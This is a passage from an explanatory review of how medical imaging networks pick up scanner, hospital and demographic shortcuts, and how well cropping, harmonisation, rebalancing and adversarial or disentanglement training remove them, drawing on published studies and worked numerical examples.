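| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Cropping lowered race recognition on the CheXpert images from 0.623 to 0.593, a larger change than the variation between training runs. It lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.004 on CheXpert and by almost nothing on MIMIC-CXR. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups also fell on CheXpert, from 0.078 to 0.068. Cropping takes little effort, so even a modest improvement like this is worth having.

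Gichoya and colleagues trained whole networks to find race in the image. The race scores in this study are much lower than theirs because Sutariya and Petersen tested how much of that information was available in a network that had learned to diagnose disease. A crop could reduce the information about race available in the diagnostic network without removing much of it from the image.

Cropping may not have reduced the race information in the network at all. On MIMIC-CXR, race recognition was the same with and without the crop. If the network had contained less information about race, the score should have fallen there too. The patterns associated with race in the cropped images may instead have differed more between the two hospitals, so a probe trained on images from one worked less well on images from the other. Training a new probe on CheXpert images would help distinguish these explanations.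 The gap between racial groups also rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035.

Masking lowered race recognition further, but it also reduced diagnostic AUROC on CheXpert by 0.046. Sutariya and Petersen had widened the masks by 60 pixels, in images 1,024 pixels wide, to keep the tissue near the lungs. They suggest that the masks' sharp edges may have become cues, a problem that a rectangular crop avoids. A mask also removes evidence of disease outside the lungs.

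Sourget and colleagues also found that networks trained on masked images did poorly on NIH X-rays, which came from another hospital system. Networks trained on images of only the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.67, depending on the disease and the shape of the mask, while those trained on complete images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. However, the researchers tested all the networks on complete images, which put those trained on masked images at a disadvantage.

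### When removal works

Removal works best when the signal is in a definite place, doesn't overlap with the evidence of disease, and has no copy elsewhere in the image. Text and measurement marks often meet these conditions. Lin and colleagues studied 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy on which sonographers had typed labels and placed calipers, the small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. They trained a network to outline organs in these images, then removed the marks from the test images by inpainting, which fills the gaps to match their surroundings.

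Accuracy fell in all four views. Lin and colleagues measured it with the Dice coefficient, which is 100 when the network's outline matches the doctor's exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The coefficient fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the head and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix, and by less for the abdomen and thigh bone. This would matter in a clinic because software may need to outline organs during the scan, before anyone has placed the calipers.

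They then trained a new network on images without the marks. To test both networks, they used 110 recordings in which a sonographer froze the picture and added labels and calipers. The anatomy in a frozen picture doesn't change, so the network's outline shouldn't change either. The overlap between the outlines from before and after the marks appeared was 82.4 for the cervix and 89.1 for the head with the original network, and 97.0 and 98.4 with the new one. Consistent outlines can still be wrong, but the increase is strong evidence that the marks no longer had much influence.

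The same removal step has to be applied to every image. If someone covers text with a black box and leaves the images without text unchanged, the box becomes a new marker. Dack and Dai avoided this by putting patches of the same size in the same corners of all their images. Inpainting avoids an obvious box, but it may leave a smooth area that a network can detect.

The COVID-19 models described earlier relied partly on the letters that mark left and right. Covering those letters would have removed one shortcut, but not the differences between collections that remain in the lung area of the images. Researchers can check directly for such differences by training a new network to identify the source of each cropped image. They need a new network because one trained on complete images may fail on the crops just because they look unfamiliar, even when the signal is still there.

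## Why can correcting brightness, colour or noise leave the signal in place?

Harmonisation processes whole images so that those from different scanners or hospitals look alike. A good correction can hide the differences from a person, but each method equalises only certain properties, such as average brightness or stain colour, and a network can still use differences in the others. Some methods also erase signs of disease or add false ones.

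### Brightness scaling and histogram matching

The simplest correction gives every image the same average brightness and the same spread:

corrected value = (value − mean of the image) ÷ standard deviation of the image

This cancels a gain and an offset that are the same across the whole image. It doesn't correct a gain that varies from place to place, or a vendor's nonlinear brightness scale.

Histogram matching can correct a nonlinear scale. A histogram is a count of the pixels at each grey level. For each grey level in the image, the software finds the level in a reference image that has the same share of pixels at or below it. If 30 per cent of the image's pixels are at or below 90, and 30 per cent of the reference image's pixels are at or below 70, the software changes every 90 to 70. The two images then have nearly the same histogram.

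A histogram doesn't show where the pixels are. A row of pixels with the values 1, 2, 1, 2 has the same histogram as the row 1, 1, 2, 2, although the first has finer stripes. Histogram matching also keeps the pixels in the same order from dark to bright, so most of the grain, blur and edges survive. In chest X-rays, most of the signal seems to be in patterns like these, judging by Dack and Dai's experiment with shuffled pixels.

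Histogram matching can also hide disease. The fluid-filled spaces in the brain look dark on a common type of MRI scan, and they grow as the brain shrinks. If a patient's scan has more dark pixels than the reference, matching brightens the extra ones, which makes the shrinkage harder to detect.

### Matching the noise

Suppose scanner B's images have twice as much noise as scanner A's, and the noise in each pixel is independent of its neighbours. Replacing each pixel in B's images with the average of a two-by-two block would reduce the noise to A's level, because averaging four independent values halves it.

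But adjacent pixels in B's images now share two of the four values averaged to make each one, so their noise has a correlation of 0.5, while in A's images the correlation is still 0. A program can easily measure this difference, because chance correlation in a patch of 500 pixels is typically only about 0.04. The coarser grain of B's noise therefore identifies its images, even though the amount of noise no longer does. The averaging has also blurred fine detail that might matter for the diagnosis.

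### Brain scans from 41 sites

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested histogram matching on 1,880 brain MRI scans from 41 sites, 867 from people with Parkinson's disease and the rest from healthy people. The researchers removed the skull, corrected gradual changes in brightness and aligned every brain to a standard atlas. They trained one network to identify the site from these scans, and another to do so after each scan's histogram had been matched to the atlas. Both networks identified the correct site 85 per cent of the time.

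A third network used deformation maps, which contain no brightness values. To make one, software warps a scan until it fits the atlas, then records the logarithm of the ratio between their volumes at each point. This discards contrast, noise and grain, and keeps mainly the shape of the brain. The network still identified the site 54 per cent of the time.

Picking one of 41 sites at random would be right about 2 per cent of the time, although always choosing the largest site would do better. As a check, Souza and colleagues randomly divided the scans into ten artificial sites. All three types of network then scored about 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

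The 54 per cent measures more than the scanner's influence. Scanners can slightly distort the brain's shape in the image, and the alignment software makes errors, but the sites also recruited people of different ages and at different stages of disease, and both affect the brain's real shape. Still, the fall from 85 to 54 per cent suggests that much of the site signal was still in the brightness values after histogram matching.

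In a follow-up study of the same scans, *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues looked for this signal inside a diagnostic model. They trained a network to detect Parkinson's disease, which it did with 74 per cent accuracy. They then retrained only its last layer to identify either the site or the scanner model. The retrained network identified the site correctly 71 per cent of the time and the scanner model 79 per cent of the time.

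An untrained network might have done as well, as Rahbar's controls showed for other brain scans. More direct evidence came from a statistical analysis that attributed about half of the association between the true and predicted diagnoses to the site. This doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because Parkinson's disease was more common at some sites, and a network that detected only the disease could produce part of the same pattern.

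### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation makes the colours of tissue slides more alike. One common method, Reinhard normalisation, separates lightness from colour and gives each channel the same average and spread as a reference slide.

Macenko normalisation uses the way stains absorb light. Each extra layer of stain blocks the same fraction of the remaining light, so the logarithm of the transmitted light depends linearly on the amount of stain. For the red, green and blue channels in turn,

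−log(share of light transmitted) = amount of haematoxylin × its absorption + amount of eosin × its absorption

The software estimates the colours of the two stains from the slide and calculates how much of each stain is in every pixel. It then rescales these amounts and redraws the slide with the reference slide's stain colours. Both methods recolour pixels one at a time, so they don't remove differences caused by scanner sharpness, compression, or how the tissue was cut and preserved.

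In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured how well networks could identify the institution that supplied a slide, before and after normalisation. They used slides of six types of cancer from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Before normalisation, the average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so the recorded differences between patients explain little of the other networks' performance. After normalisation, the AUROC was still above 0.85 for every method and cancer. Converting the slides to greyscale lowered it the most.

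Howard and colleagues also calculated simple statistics for each slide. Some described colour, such as the average amount of red, and others described texture by comparing neighbouring pixels. In breast cancer, normalisation reduced some of the colour differences between sites but hardly changed the texture differences. Even the average red, green and blue values still differed significantly between sites after every normalisation method.

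One experiment isolated the effect of colour by taking slides of 69 patients from a single institution and increasing the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of them by up to 5 per cent. A network could identify the altered slides perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The most effective normalisation method lowered this only to 0.934, although these methods are meant to correct colour changes.

### Keeping each site on one side of the split

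Because normalisation left the site detectable, Howard and colleagues recommend keeping all of a site's slides in the same group when testing models by cross-validation. In ordinary three-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into three groups, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each group has served as the test. Slides from one site usually end up in all three groups, so a model can benefit from recognising the site. Howard and colleagues used an optimisation program to assign whole sites to groups so that the share of patients with the feature of interest is as equal as possible across groups.

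They compared the two kinds of split for 58 features, including mutations, survival and the patients' ancestry. With ordinary splits, models could predict 56 of them better than chance. When the researchers kept sites together, the AUROC fell for 51 of those 56, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average fall over all 58 features was 0.069, but some features lost much more:

| Feature | AUROC, ordinary split | AUROC, sites kept together |
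|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Most features that a pathologist can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade, changed little or not at all. This is consistent with models using the site mainly when the tissue contained little evidence.

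Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in performance. A model may also do worse because it wasn't trained on the new site's stain, or because a real association between tissue and mutation exists only among one hospital's patients. Some of the mutations were rare, so chance also affects their scores.

The 2023 study of the same archive by Dehkharghanian and colleagues showed that training a network on cancer types makes its output more informative about the institution. Cancer type itself gives some information about the institution, since 57 of the 141 institutions had supplied only one type, but the difference persisted within single types of cancer. There, the institution could be identified from the cancer-trained network's output 14 percentage points more accurately on average than from the output of a network trained on everyday photographs.

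They also found the signal in image search, where software looks for the slides most similar to a given one. Ten of the 40 prostate cancer slides in their test came from the University of Pittsburgh. When they searched for the five closest matches to each of these ten, 43 of the 50 results were also from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A pathologist using such a tool to find similar tumours might mostly find slides from the same laboratory.

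Dehkharghanian and colleagues suspect that image noise is one of the cues. They showed that histogram equalisation, a common way to increase contrast, makes this noise more prominent, so a correction can strengthen one signal while weakening another. They also caution that keeping each site's images together gives a better estimate of a model's performance but doesn't stop the model from learning shortcuts.

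### ComBat

ComBat is a statistical correction for measurements taken from images, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer in different regions. According to *Site effects how-to and when*, it began as a method for gene-expression data and is now widely used in brain imaging. Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, give its model, which for measurement v of person j at site i is

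y<sub>ijv</sub> = α<sub>v</sub> + x<sub>ij</sub>β<sub>v</sub> + γ<sub>iv</sub> + δ<sub>iv</sub>e<sub>ijv</sub>

Here α is the measurement's overall level and xβ is the effect of known facts about the person, such as age, sex and diagnosis. The additive site term, γ, shifts all of a site's values up or down. The multiplicative site term, δ, makes them more or less spread out, and e is the remaining variation between people. ComBat estimates these terms and then calculates

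corrected y = (y − α − xβ − γ) ÷ δ + α + xβ

Suppose a brain region is 2.5 mm thick on average, and one site's scanner adds 0.2 mm (γ) and makes the spread 1.5 times as wide (δ). For a person of average age with no other known effects, ComBat corrects a measurement of 3.0 mm to (3.0 − 2.5 − 0.2) ÷ 1.5 + 2.5 = 2.7 mm. Estimates of γ and δ are unreliable when a site has few scans, so ComBat makes them more stable by pooling information across all the measurements from that site.

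ComBat corrects each measurement separately, so it can miss differences in how measurements relate to each other. For example, two regions might each have the same average thickness and spread at sites A and B, but tend to be thick or thin together at A and vary independently at B. ComBat would have nothing to correct, but a model could still use the pattern to help identify the site.

Chen and colleagues developed an extension, CovBat, for this problem. After running ComBat, it finds the main patterns in which measurements vary together and equalises each pattern's average and spread between sites. They tested both methods on 62 thickness measurements from each of 505 people in an Alzheimer's study. They repeatedly trained a model on a random half of the people and tested it on the other half:

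| Correction | AUROC for identifying Siemens scanners | AUROC for detecting Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| ComBat | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| CovBat | 0.46 | 0.79 |

After CovBat, the model could no longer identify the scanner's manufacturer, and it detected the disease slightly better than without correction. However, the same sites appeared in both halves of the data, so the result doesn't show how well a model would do at a new hospital. A new hospital would also have to supply several scans before anyone could estimate its site terms, and Chen and colleagues had to exclude 78 of the 142 sites because they had fewer than three people each. A set of 62 measurements also contains much less information than a whole scan, so there are fewer places for a signal to remain.

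ComBat has done worse on tissue slides. Pathologists' software increasingly relies on foundation models, large networks trained on many slides, and feeds their output into smaller diagnostic models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the medical centre can be predicted from this output more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer.

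Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, applied ComBat to the output of six foundation models. They used four cancer datasets, each with slides from two centres, and two ways of combining a slide's patches into one diagnosis, for 48 settings in total. In each setting, they trained models on sets in which the association between centre and diagnosis ranged from none to complete, tested them on slides with no such association, and averaged the balanced accuracy over all strengths of association.

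ComBat lowered this average in 34 of the 48 settings and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, ComBat helped in 9 of 12 settings, once by 7.8 points. On breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, it helped in only 1 of 12 and once worsened the result by 8.5 points.

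The harm may arise because, when disease and centre are associated, the estimate of the centre's effect includes part of the disease's effect. If disease and centre coincided completely, no calculation could separate their effects. The Cancer Genome Atlas set also had only 39 slides of the rarer cancer type, which makes any estimate less reliable.

Combining corrections does not seem to solve the problem either. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) studied 20 foundation models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), performance still fell between medical centres even after they both normalised the stain and corrected the models' output.

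### Translating images between scanners

With learned image translation, nobody has to specify which properties to equalise. A widely used design, CycleGAN, needs only a collection of images from each scanner, and the patients can be different. One network, the generator, converts images from scanner A into the style of scanner B. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell the converted images from real B images, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer do so reliably. To keep the content of the image, a second generator converts the result back to A's style, and training also reduces

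|image converted to B and back − original image|

In principle this can equalise texture as well as brightness. But it removes only differences that the discriminator has learned to detect, and another network may detect more. The converted image must also contain enough information to reconstruct the original when it is converted back to A. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks*, a 2021 review of cancer imaging, describes evidence that the images CycleGAN converts contain hidden features of the originals. A converted image may therefore look like one from B but still contain signs that it came from A.

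Translation can also change the diagnosis. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained CycleGANs to convert one type of brain MRI image into another, using simulated scans. Half of the original images showed a tumour. They trained 11 models, varying the share of target images with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent. As the share rose, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the converted images. The model trained with no tumours in the target images erased tumours that were in the originals, while the one trained with tumours in every target image added false ones.

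The discriminator can use any difference between the two collections to identify converted images, including how common the disease is. If every target image is healthy, a tumour shows that an image was converted, so training pushes the generator to remove the tumour.

Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, but confounded data can cause a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the disease was much more common at A, so training a network to make A's images indistinguishable from B's would reward it for removing signs of disease.

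A simpler model, trained pixel by pixel on matching pairs of images, changed the tumours least, but it failed when none of its training pairs contained tumours. It also needs scans of the same patients from both machines, which hospitals rarely have. Cohen and colleagues advise against using translated images for diagnosis but don't object to using them as extra training data.

### Five corrections for two photoacoustic scanners

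General-purpose methods might fail because they aren't designed for a particular machine's faults, so Bender and colleagues wrote corrections for specific faults in their photoacoustic scanners. These machines send laser pulses into the body, where tissue absorbs the light, warms slightly and gives off ultrasound. An arc of 256 sensors records the sound, and software calculates an image from it. Repeating this with different wavelengths of light helps show how much oxygen the blood contains.

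The researchers used calf images of 153 people with peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs) and 142 healthy people. Two scanners of the same model took the images, each at six wavelengths. Scanner 1 had four broken sensors and electrical interference that produced rings. In scanner 2, every eighth sensor recorded sound slightly too early.

They made five corrections:

1. They shifted the early signals to line up with those of neighbouring sensors.
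2. They reduced the electrical interference in the outer sensors only, because doing so in all the sensors had weakened the signal from the tissue.
3. They averaged eight consecutive frames to reduce random noise.
4. They replaced the signals of broken sensors with estimates from the nearest working ones.
5. They moved the image so that the skin was always at the same depth.

They measured the effect with the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, an index that compares two tables covering every pair of people. One table lists how similar the pair's images are, and the other lists whether the same device took them. The index is 0 if the tables are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The corrections lowered it from 0.440 to 0.189. The same index for disease only fell from 0.045 to 0.043, which suggests that the corrections had not removed much information about the disease.

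A network trained on the corrected images still identified the device with an AUROC of 1.0. It did so even when the researchers cut away everything above the skin, where many of the faults were most visible. On patches of 3 by 3 mm, each about 1 per cent of the image, the AUROC was 0.98 with all six wavelengths and 0.74 with one. The 0.74 is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.85) because the test set had only 64 people.

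The index and the AUROC can differ this much because they measure different things. If a device alters one small feature of every image in the same way, that feature identifies the device every time, but the index is low because most of the similarity between two people's images depends on other features. Bender and colleagues also calculated the index from only the main patterns of variation, which covered 80 per cent of the total variation, while the network could use all of it.

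They then tested whether the remaining signal affected diagnosis. They trained models to detect artery disease on sets of 96 people, 48 imaged by each device and 48 with the disease. The sets differed only in the correlation between device and disease (φ), which changed in nine steps from −1 to 1. At φ = 0.25, for example, device 1 had imaged 30 of the diseased people and device 2 the other 18.

At φ = 0, the models were about equally accurate on both devices. Bias was already evident at |φ| = 0.25, where models tended to classify people as diseased on one device and healthy on the other, and it grew as the correlation strengthened. At |φ| = 1, the models' predictions depended entirely on the device. Models trained at φ = −0.5 scored well only if the test images had an equal or stronger correlation in the same direction. Bender and colleagues suggest that the models were so susceptible because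 the disease (AUROC about 0.77) was much harder to detect than the device.

The two scanners were different versions of the same model, one with the CE mark required for sale in Europe and one without. Some of the signal may therefore come from differences between the versions, and two identical scanners might be harder to tell apart. The corrections were incomplete. At φ = −1, heat maps showed that the models focused on an arc typical of the electrical interference that the second step was meant to reduce.

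### Where correction has helped at new sites

Correction can still improve results at hospitals that supplied no training data. In the study by Howard and colleagues, 35.7 per cent of the predictable features became undetectable at new sites when the slides had no stain normalisation. The share fell to 26.8 per cent with Reinhard normalisation and 17.5 per cent with Macenko normalisation. Most features still lost some accuracy at new sites, whichever method the researchers used.

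Clipping the images to the display window also greatly improved the results of the mammography model that Lu and colleagues tested on images from another manufacturer's scanner. All of the model's training images had come from one scanner, so it could not have learned a link between scanner and diagnosis. Clipping helped by making the new scanner's images more like the training images. A correction can therefore make a model work better at a new hospital even if a network can still identify the scanner from the corrected images.

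Greyscale conversion hid the source of the slides best, but Howard and colleagues warn that it probably also discards useful biological information. They advise against equalising texture between sites, because texture is closely related to the biology of the tumour. They recommend continuing to use stain normalisation to improve accuracy, and keeping all of a site's slides in either the training set or the test set to find out how much accuracy remains.

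## Can rebalancing the data or changing the training remove the dependence?

Researchers can leave the acquisition signal in the images and try to make it useless. If the disease is equally common on every scanner in the training data, recognising the scanner doesn't help the model predict the diagnosis. Researchers can get closer to this balance by choosing or weighting the training images, or they can penalise the model during training for encoding information about the scanner. These methods fail when scanner and disease coincide completely, and most of them require a record of which scanner took each image.

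### Choosing and weighting the images

Undersampling discards images from the larger groups. In the earlier example, hospital A has 300 diseased and 700 healthy patients, and hospital B has 20 and 980. Making all four groups equal would leave 20 patients in each, or 80 of the original 2,000.

Matching, which pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one from the same hospital, wastes less data. It gives 300 pairs at A and 20 at B. Half of the selected patients at each hospital are then diseased, so the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. This keeps all 320 diseased patients but discards 1,360 healthy ones.

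Reweighting keeps every image but makes some count more than others in the training error:

weight = images expected if hospital and diagnosis were unrelated ÷ actual images

Across both hospitals, 16 per cent of patients are diseased, so we would expect 160 diseased patients at B. There are only 20, so each gets a weight of eight, while each of the 300 at A gets a weight of about half. This reduces the correlation between hospital and diagnosis to zero, but 20 people now account for half of the total weight in the diseased class. The effective sample size for the 320 diseased patients is 75, using the standard formula of the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Oversampling, which repeats images from the small groups, has a similar effect, and a network may memorise the repeated images.

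All of these methods start from a table of device against diagnosis, so they only work when the device is known. The file header often lacks information it should contain, as Selby and colleagues found with X-ray views.

Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel, in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, tested how much balance matters. They combined chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou with X-rays of adults from the United States. Making the four groups (children and adults, with and without pneumonia) equal in size cut the collection from 29,143 images to 6,336. From these they built training sets with different degrees of confounding, and they tested the networks on a balanced set. Wherever there was confounding, the table gives two scores, one for training with mostly children among the diseased patients and one for training with mostly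 adults.

| Diseased patients from one age group, healthy ones from the other | AUROC, children | AUROC, adults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 85% | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.75 and 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.68 and 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.81 and 0.77 | 0.56 and 0.54 |

The children's pneumonia was easier to detect, and performance on their images hardly changed until the confounding was complete. The adults' AUROC also fell only slightly at 85 per cent, but when most adults in the training set were healthy, the network found only 4 per cent of the diseased adults in the test set, compared with 75 per cent after balanced training. (The published table seems to have the two directions switched, so this reading follows the accompanying text.) The network still ranked adults almost as well, but it scored nearly all of them below the threshold for a diagnosis.

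The two collections differed in country, equipment and processing as well as age, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the networks used.

### When scanner and disease coincide

Suppose scanner A imaged every diseased patient and scanner B every healthy one. Then a rule that detects the disease and a rule that detects the scanner give the same answer for every image. They have the same error on the training data and on any random test split, however the images are weighted.

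If a dataset's sick patients were all scanned on scanner A and its healthy patients all on scanner B, cloudier lungs in the sick patients' images could arise in two ways. The disease may make the lungs cloudier while the scanners are identical, or scanner A may make all lungs look cloudier while the disease leaves no visible trace. More images of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well, so no method can separate them from the data alone. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as images of healthy patients from scanner A, scans of the same phantom on both machines, or medical knowledge of what the disease looks like.

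*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) created this situation with breast MRI scans from a single institution. In the training and validation sets, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5 tesla scanner and every slice without one from a 3 tesla scanner. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. Two standard networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on the validation set, but only 52 and 55 per cent on 150 test patients for whom field strength and tumour were unrelated. Networks trained without this confounding scored 77 to 82 per cent on the test patients. Ten repetitions with different patients gave much the same result.

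Complete confounding doesn't always do this much damage. When Won and colleagues took all the slices with tumours from white patients and all the slices without tumours from Asian patients, test accuracy was still 71 to 72 per cent. Ethnicity was presumably harder to detect in these images than field strength, so the networks learned more about the tumours. But the researchers could not have predicted from the training data alone which of the two outcomes they would get.

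The way a dataset's records are organised can also make it look completely confounded. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer. Researchers therefore have to combine each institution's codes before they can balance cancer types across institutions.

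### An error bound for partial confounding

Most datasets have at least a few diseased and healthy patients from every device, so a natural aim is a model whose output contains no information about the hospital. This requirement guarantees errors if the disease is more common at one hospital.

Suppose the model labels a share q of patients as diseased. Its output is independent of the hospital, so q is the same at A and B. At either hospital, counting everything as a share of that hospital's patients,

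q − prevalence = false alarms − missed cases

The error rate is the sum of false alarms and missed cases, which can't be smaller than the difference between them. It is therefore at least |q − prevalence|. The prevalence is 0.30 at A and 0.02 at B, so

error at A + error at B ≥ |q − 0.30| + |q − 0.02| ≥ 0.28

The last step holds because moving q closer to one prevalence moves it away from the other. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for every training method. They studied fairness between groups of people, but the proof applies equally to hospitals or scanners.

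With 1,000 patients at each hospital, the minimum of 0.28 amounts to 280 errors. If the model labels 2 per cent of patients as diseased, it misses at least 280 of the 300 diseased patients at A. If it labels 30 per cent, it raises at least 280 false alarms at B. A model that labels everyone healthy also meets the requirement, and its two error rates add up to 0.32. Even if the images showed disease perfectly, a model that meets the requirement could reduce that total only slightly, to 0.28 at best.

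The bound falls to zero when the prevalences are equal, so the requirement does no such harm on rebalanced data.

### Independence within each diagnosis

A better requirement is that the model's output be independent of the hospital separately among diseased patients and among healthy patients. A perfect model meets it because it flags every diseased patient and no healthy one at both hospitals. An imperfect model also meets it if it flags, for example, 90 per cent of diseased patients and 10 per cent of healthy patients at each hospital. That model flags 34 per cent of all patients at A and about 12 per cent at B, and these shares differ only because the disease is more common at A.

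Imposing both requirements at once would make the model useless. If the model flags a share s of diseased patients and f of healthy ones at each hospital, the share of all patients it flags is

f + prevalence × (s − f)

The share of patients flagged can be the same at A and B only if 0.28 × (s − f) = 0, so s must equal f. The model then flags healthy patients as often as diseased ones. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They also show that a model can keep some predictive power if it removes only part of the group information, but that the trade-off gets worse as the difference in prevalence grows.

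Independence within each diagnosis requires diseased and healthy patients from every device. If B had no diseased patients, the diseased patients at A could not be compared with any at B. Even with 20 diseased patients at B, the comparison would be rough, because an estimated detection rate of 90 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

A model that meets this requirement also can't give the correct probability of disease at both hospitals, unless it is perfect. To get that probability, someone has to combine the model's score with the prevalence at each hospital using Bayes' rule.

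### Adversarial training and disentanglement

A diagnostic network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then calculates the diagnosis from them. In adversarial training, a second classifier learns to predict the scanner from the same numbers. The part of the network that produces the representation, called the encoder, learns to minimise

error in predicting the disease − λ × error in predicting the scanner

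Training therefore favours numbers that help predict the diagnosis but not the scanner, and λ sets the balance between these aims. On confounded data, this pushes the model towards complete independence from the scanner, the requirement that produces the error bound. Researchers can avoid this by rebalancing the data first or by comparing scanners only within each diagnosis. As with image translation, one classifier's failure to identify the scanner doesn't prove that another would fail.

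Feature disentanglement splits the representation into one part for the disease and one for the scanner. The model is trained to predict the disease label from the first part and the scanner label from the second, with a penalty when the two parts are statistically related. One penalty, distance correlation, measures whether images that are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. Another is the mutual information between the two parts, which an additional network has to estimate.

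In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared these methods on two medical datasets. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye, with simulated acquisition noise as the shortcut. They simulated the noise by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail. The shortcut agreed with the diagnosis in 95 per cent of the training data and disagreed with it in 95 per cent of the reversed test set.

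| Training method | X-rays, balanced test | X-rays, reversed test | Eye scans, balanced test | Eye scans, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing by oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
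| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over five training runs. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did nearly as well as any other method. Distance correlation hardly helped without rebalancing, perhaps because its penalty conflicts with predicting the diagnosis when the two labels are closely linked. If each part of the representation predicted its own label perfectly, the two parts would be strongly related, which the penalty discourages. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing alone and 3 for rebalancing plus distance correlation.

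Müller and Berens also tested how well the shortcut could be predicted from the part of the representation meant for the disease. On the eye scans, the accuracy was 84 per cent after standard training and 80 per cent after rebalancing, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet rebalancing had raised the AUROC on the reversed test from 0.74 to 0.90. The network still contained the information about the noise but relied on it much less. Combining rebalancing with distance correlation lowered the accuracy of predicting the shortcut to 55 per cent.

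The methods helped most when the confounding was severe. On the eye scans, the gains were clear only when about 90 per cent or more of the training images with added noise showed drusen.

The benchmark is a favourable test in some ways, because each dataset had a single known shortcut with only two values and the only acquisition signal was artificial. Müller and Berens caution that a model may switch to another shortcut when training suppresses the one being targeted.

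### Protecting the worst-performing group

Standard training minimises the average error, so the resulting model can do badly on small groups. In the two-hospital example, the diseased patients at B are 1 per cent of the data, and a model that misses all of them can still have a low average error. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the data into groups by hospital and diagnosis, and gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. A model that relies on the hospital to predict disease does badly on the diseased patients at B, so their weight increases.

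Group DRO requires a hospital label for each patient, but a related method called Just Train Twice does not. It trains a network once, gives extra weight to the images that this network got wrong, and trains again. If the first network relied on a shortcut, its mistakes should include many images for which the shortcut was misleading, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. But the mistakes will also include mislabeled images and images that are hard to interpret, and giving those extra weight may do harm.

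### Randomising the appearance

Augmentation randomly changes properties of the training images, such as their brightness, contrast, stain colour or compression. This makes those properties less useful for predicting the label.

Suppose scanner B makes every image 10 grey levels brighter than scanner A, and the images are otherwise equally bright. Brightness alone then identifies the scanner perfectly. If the training program adds a random amount between −50 and 50 to each image, the AUROC for identifying the scanner from brightness falls to about 0.60. The signal is much weaker but still there, and a wider range would weaken it further.

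Augmentation doesn't require a record of the scanner, but researchers have to choose which image properties to vary. Randomly varying brightness doesn't stop a model from relying on noise texture. Large changes can also hide evidence of disease, such as a meaningful difference in colour.

In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strong augmentation to train an adapter (a small set of additional weights) for models of tissue slides. Models with the adapter showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

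### Treating the shortcut as a calibration problem

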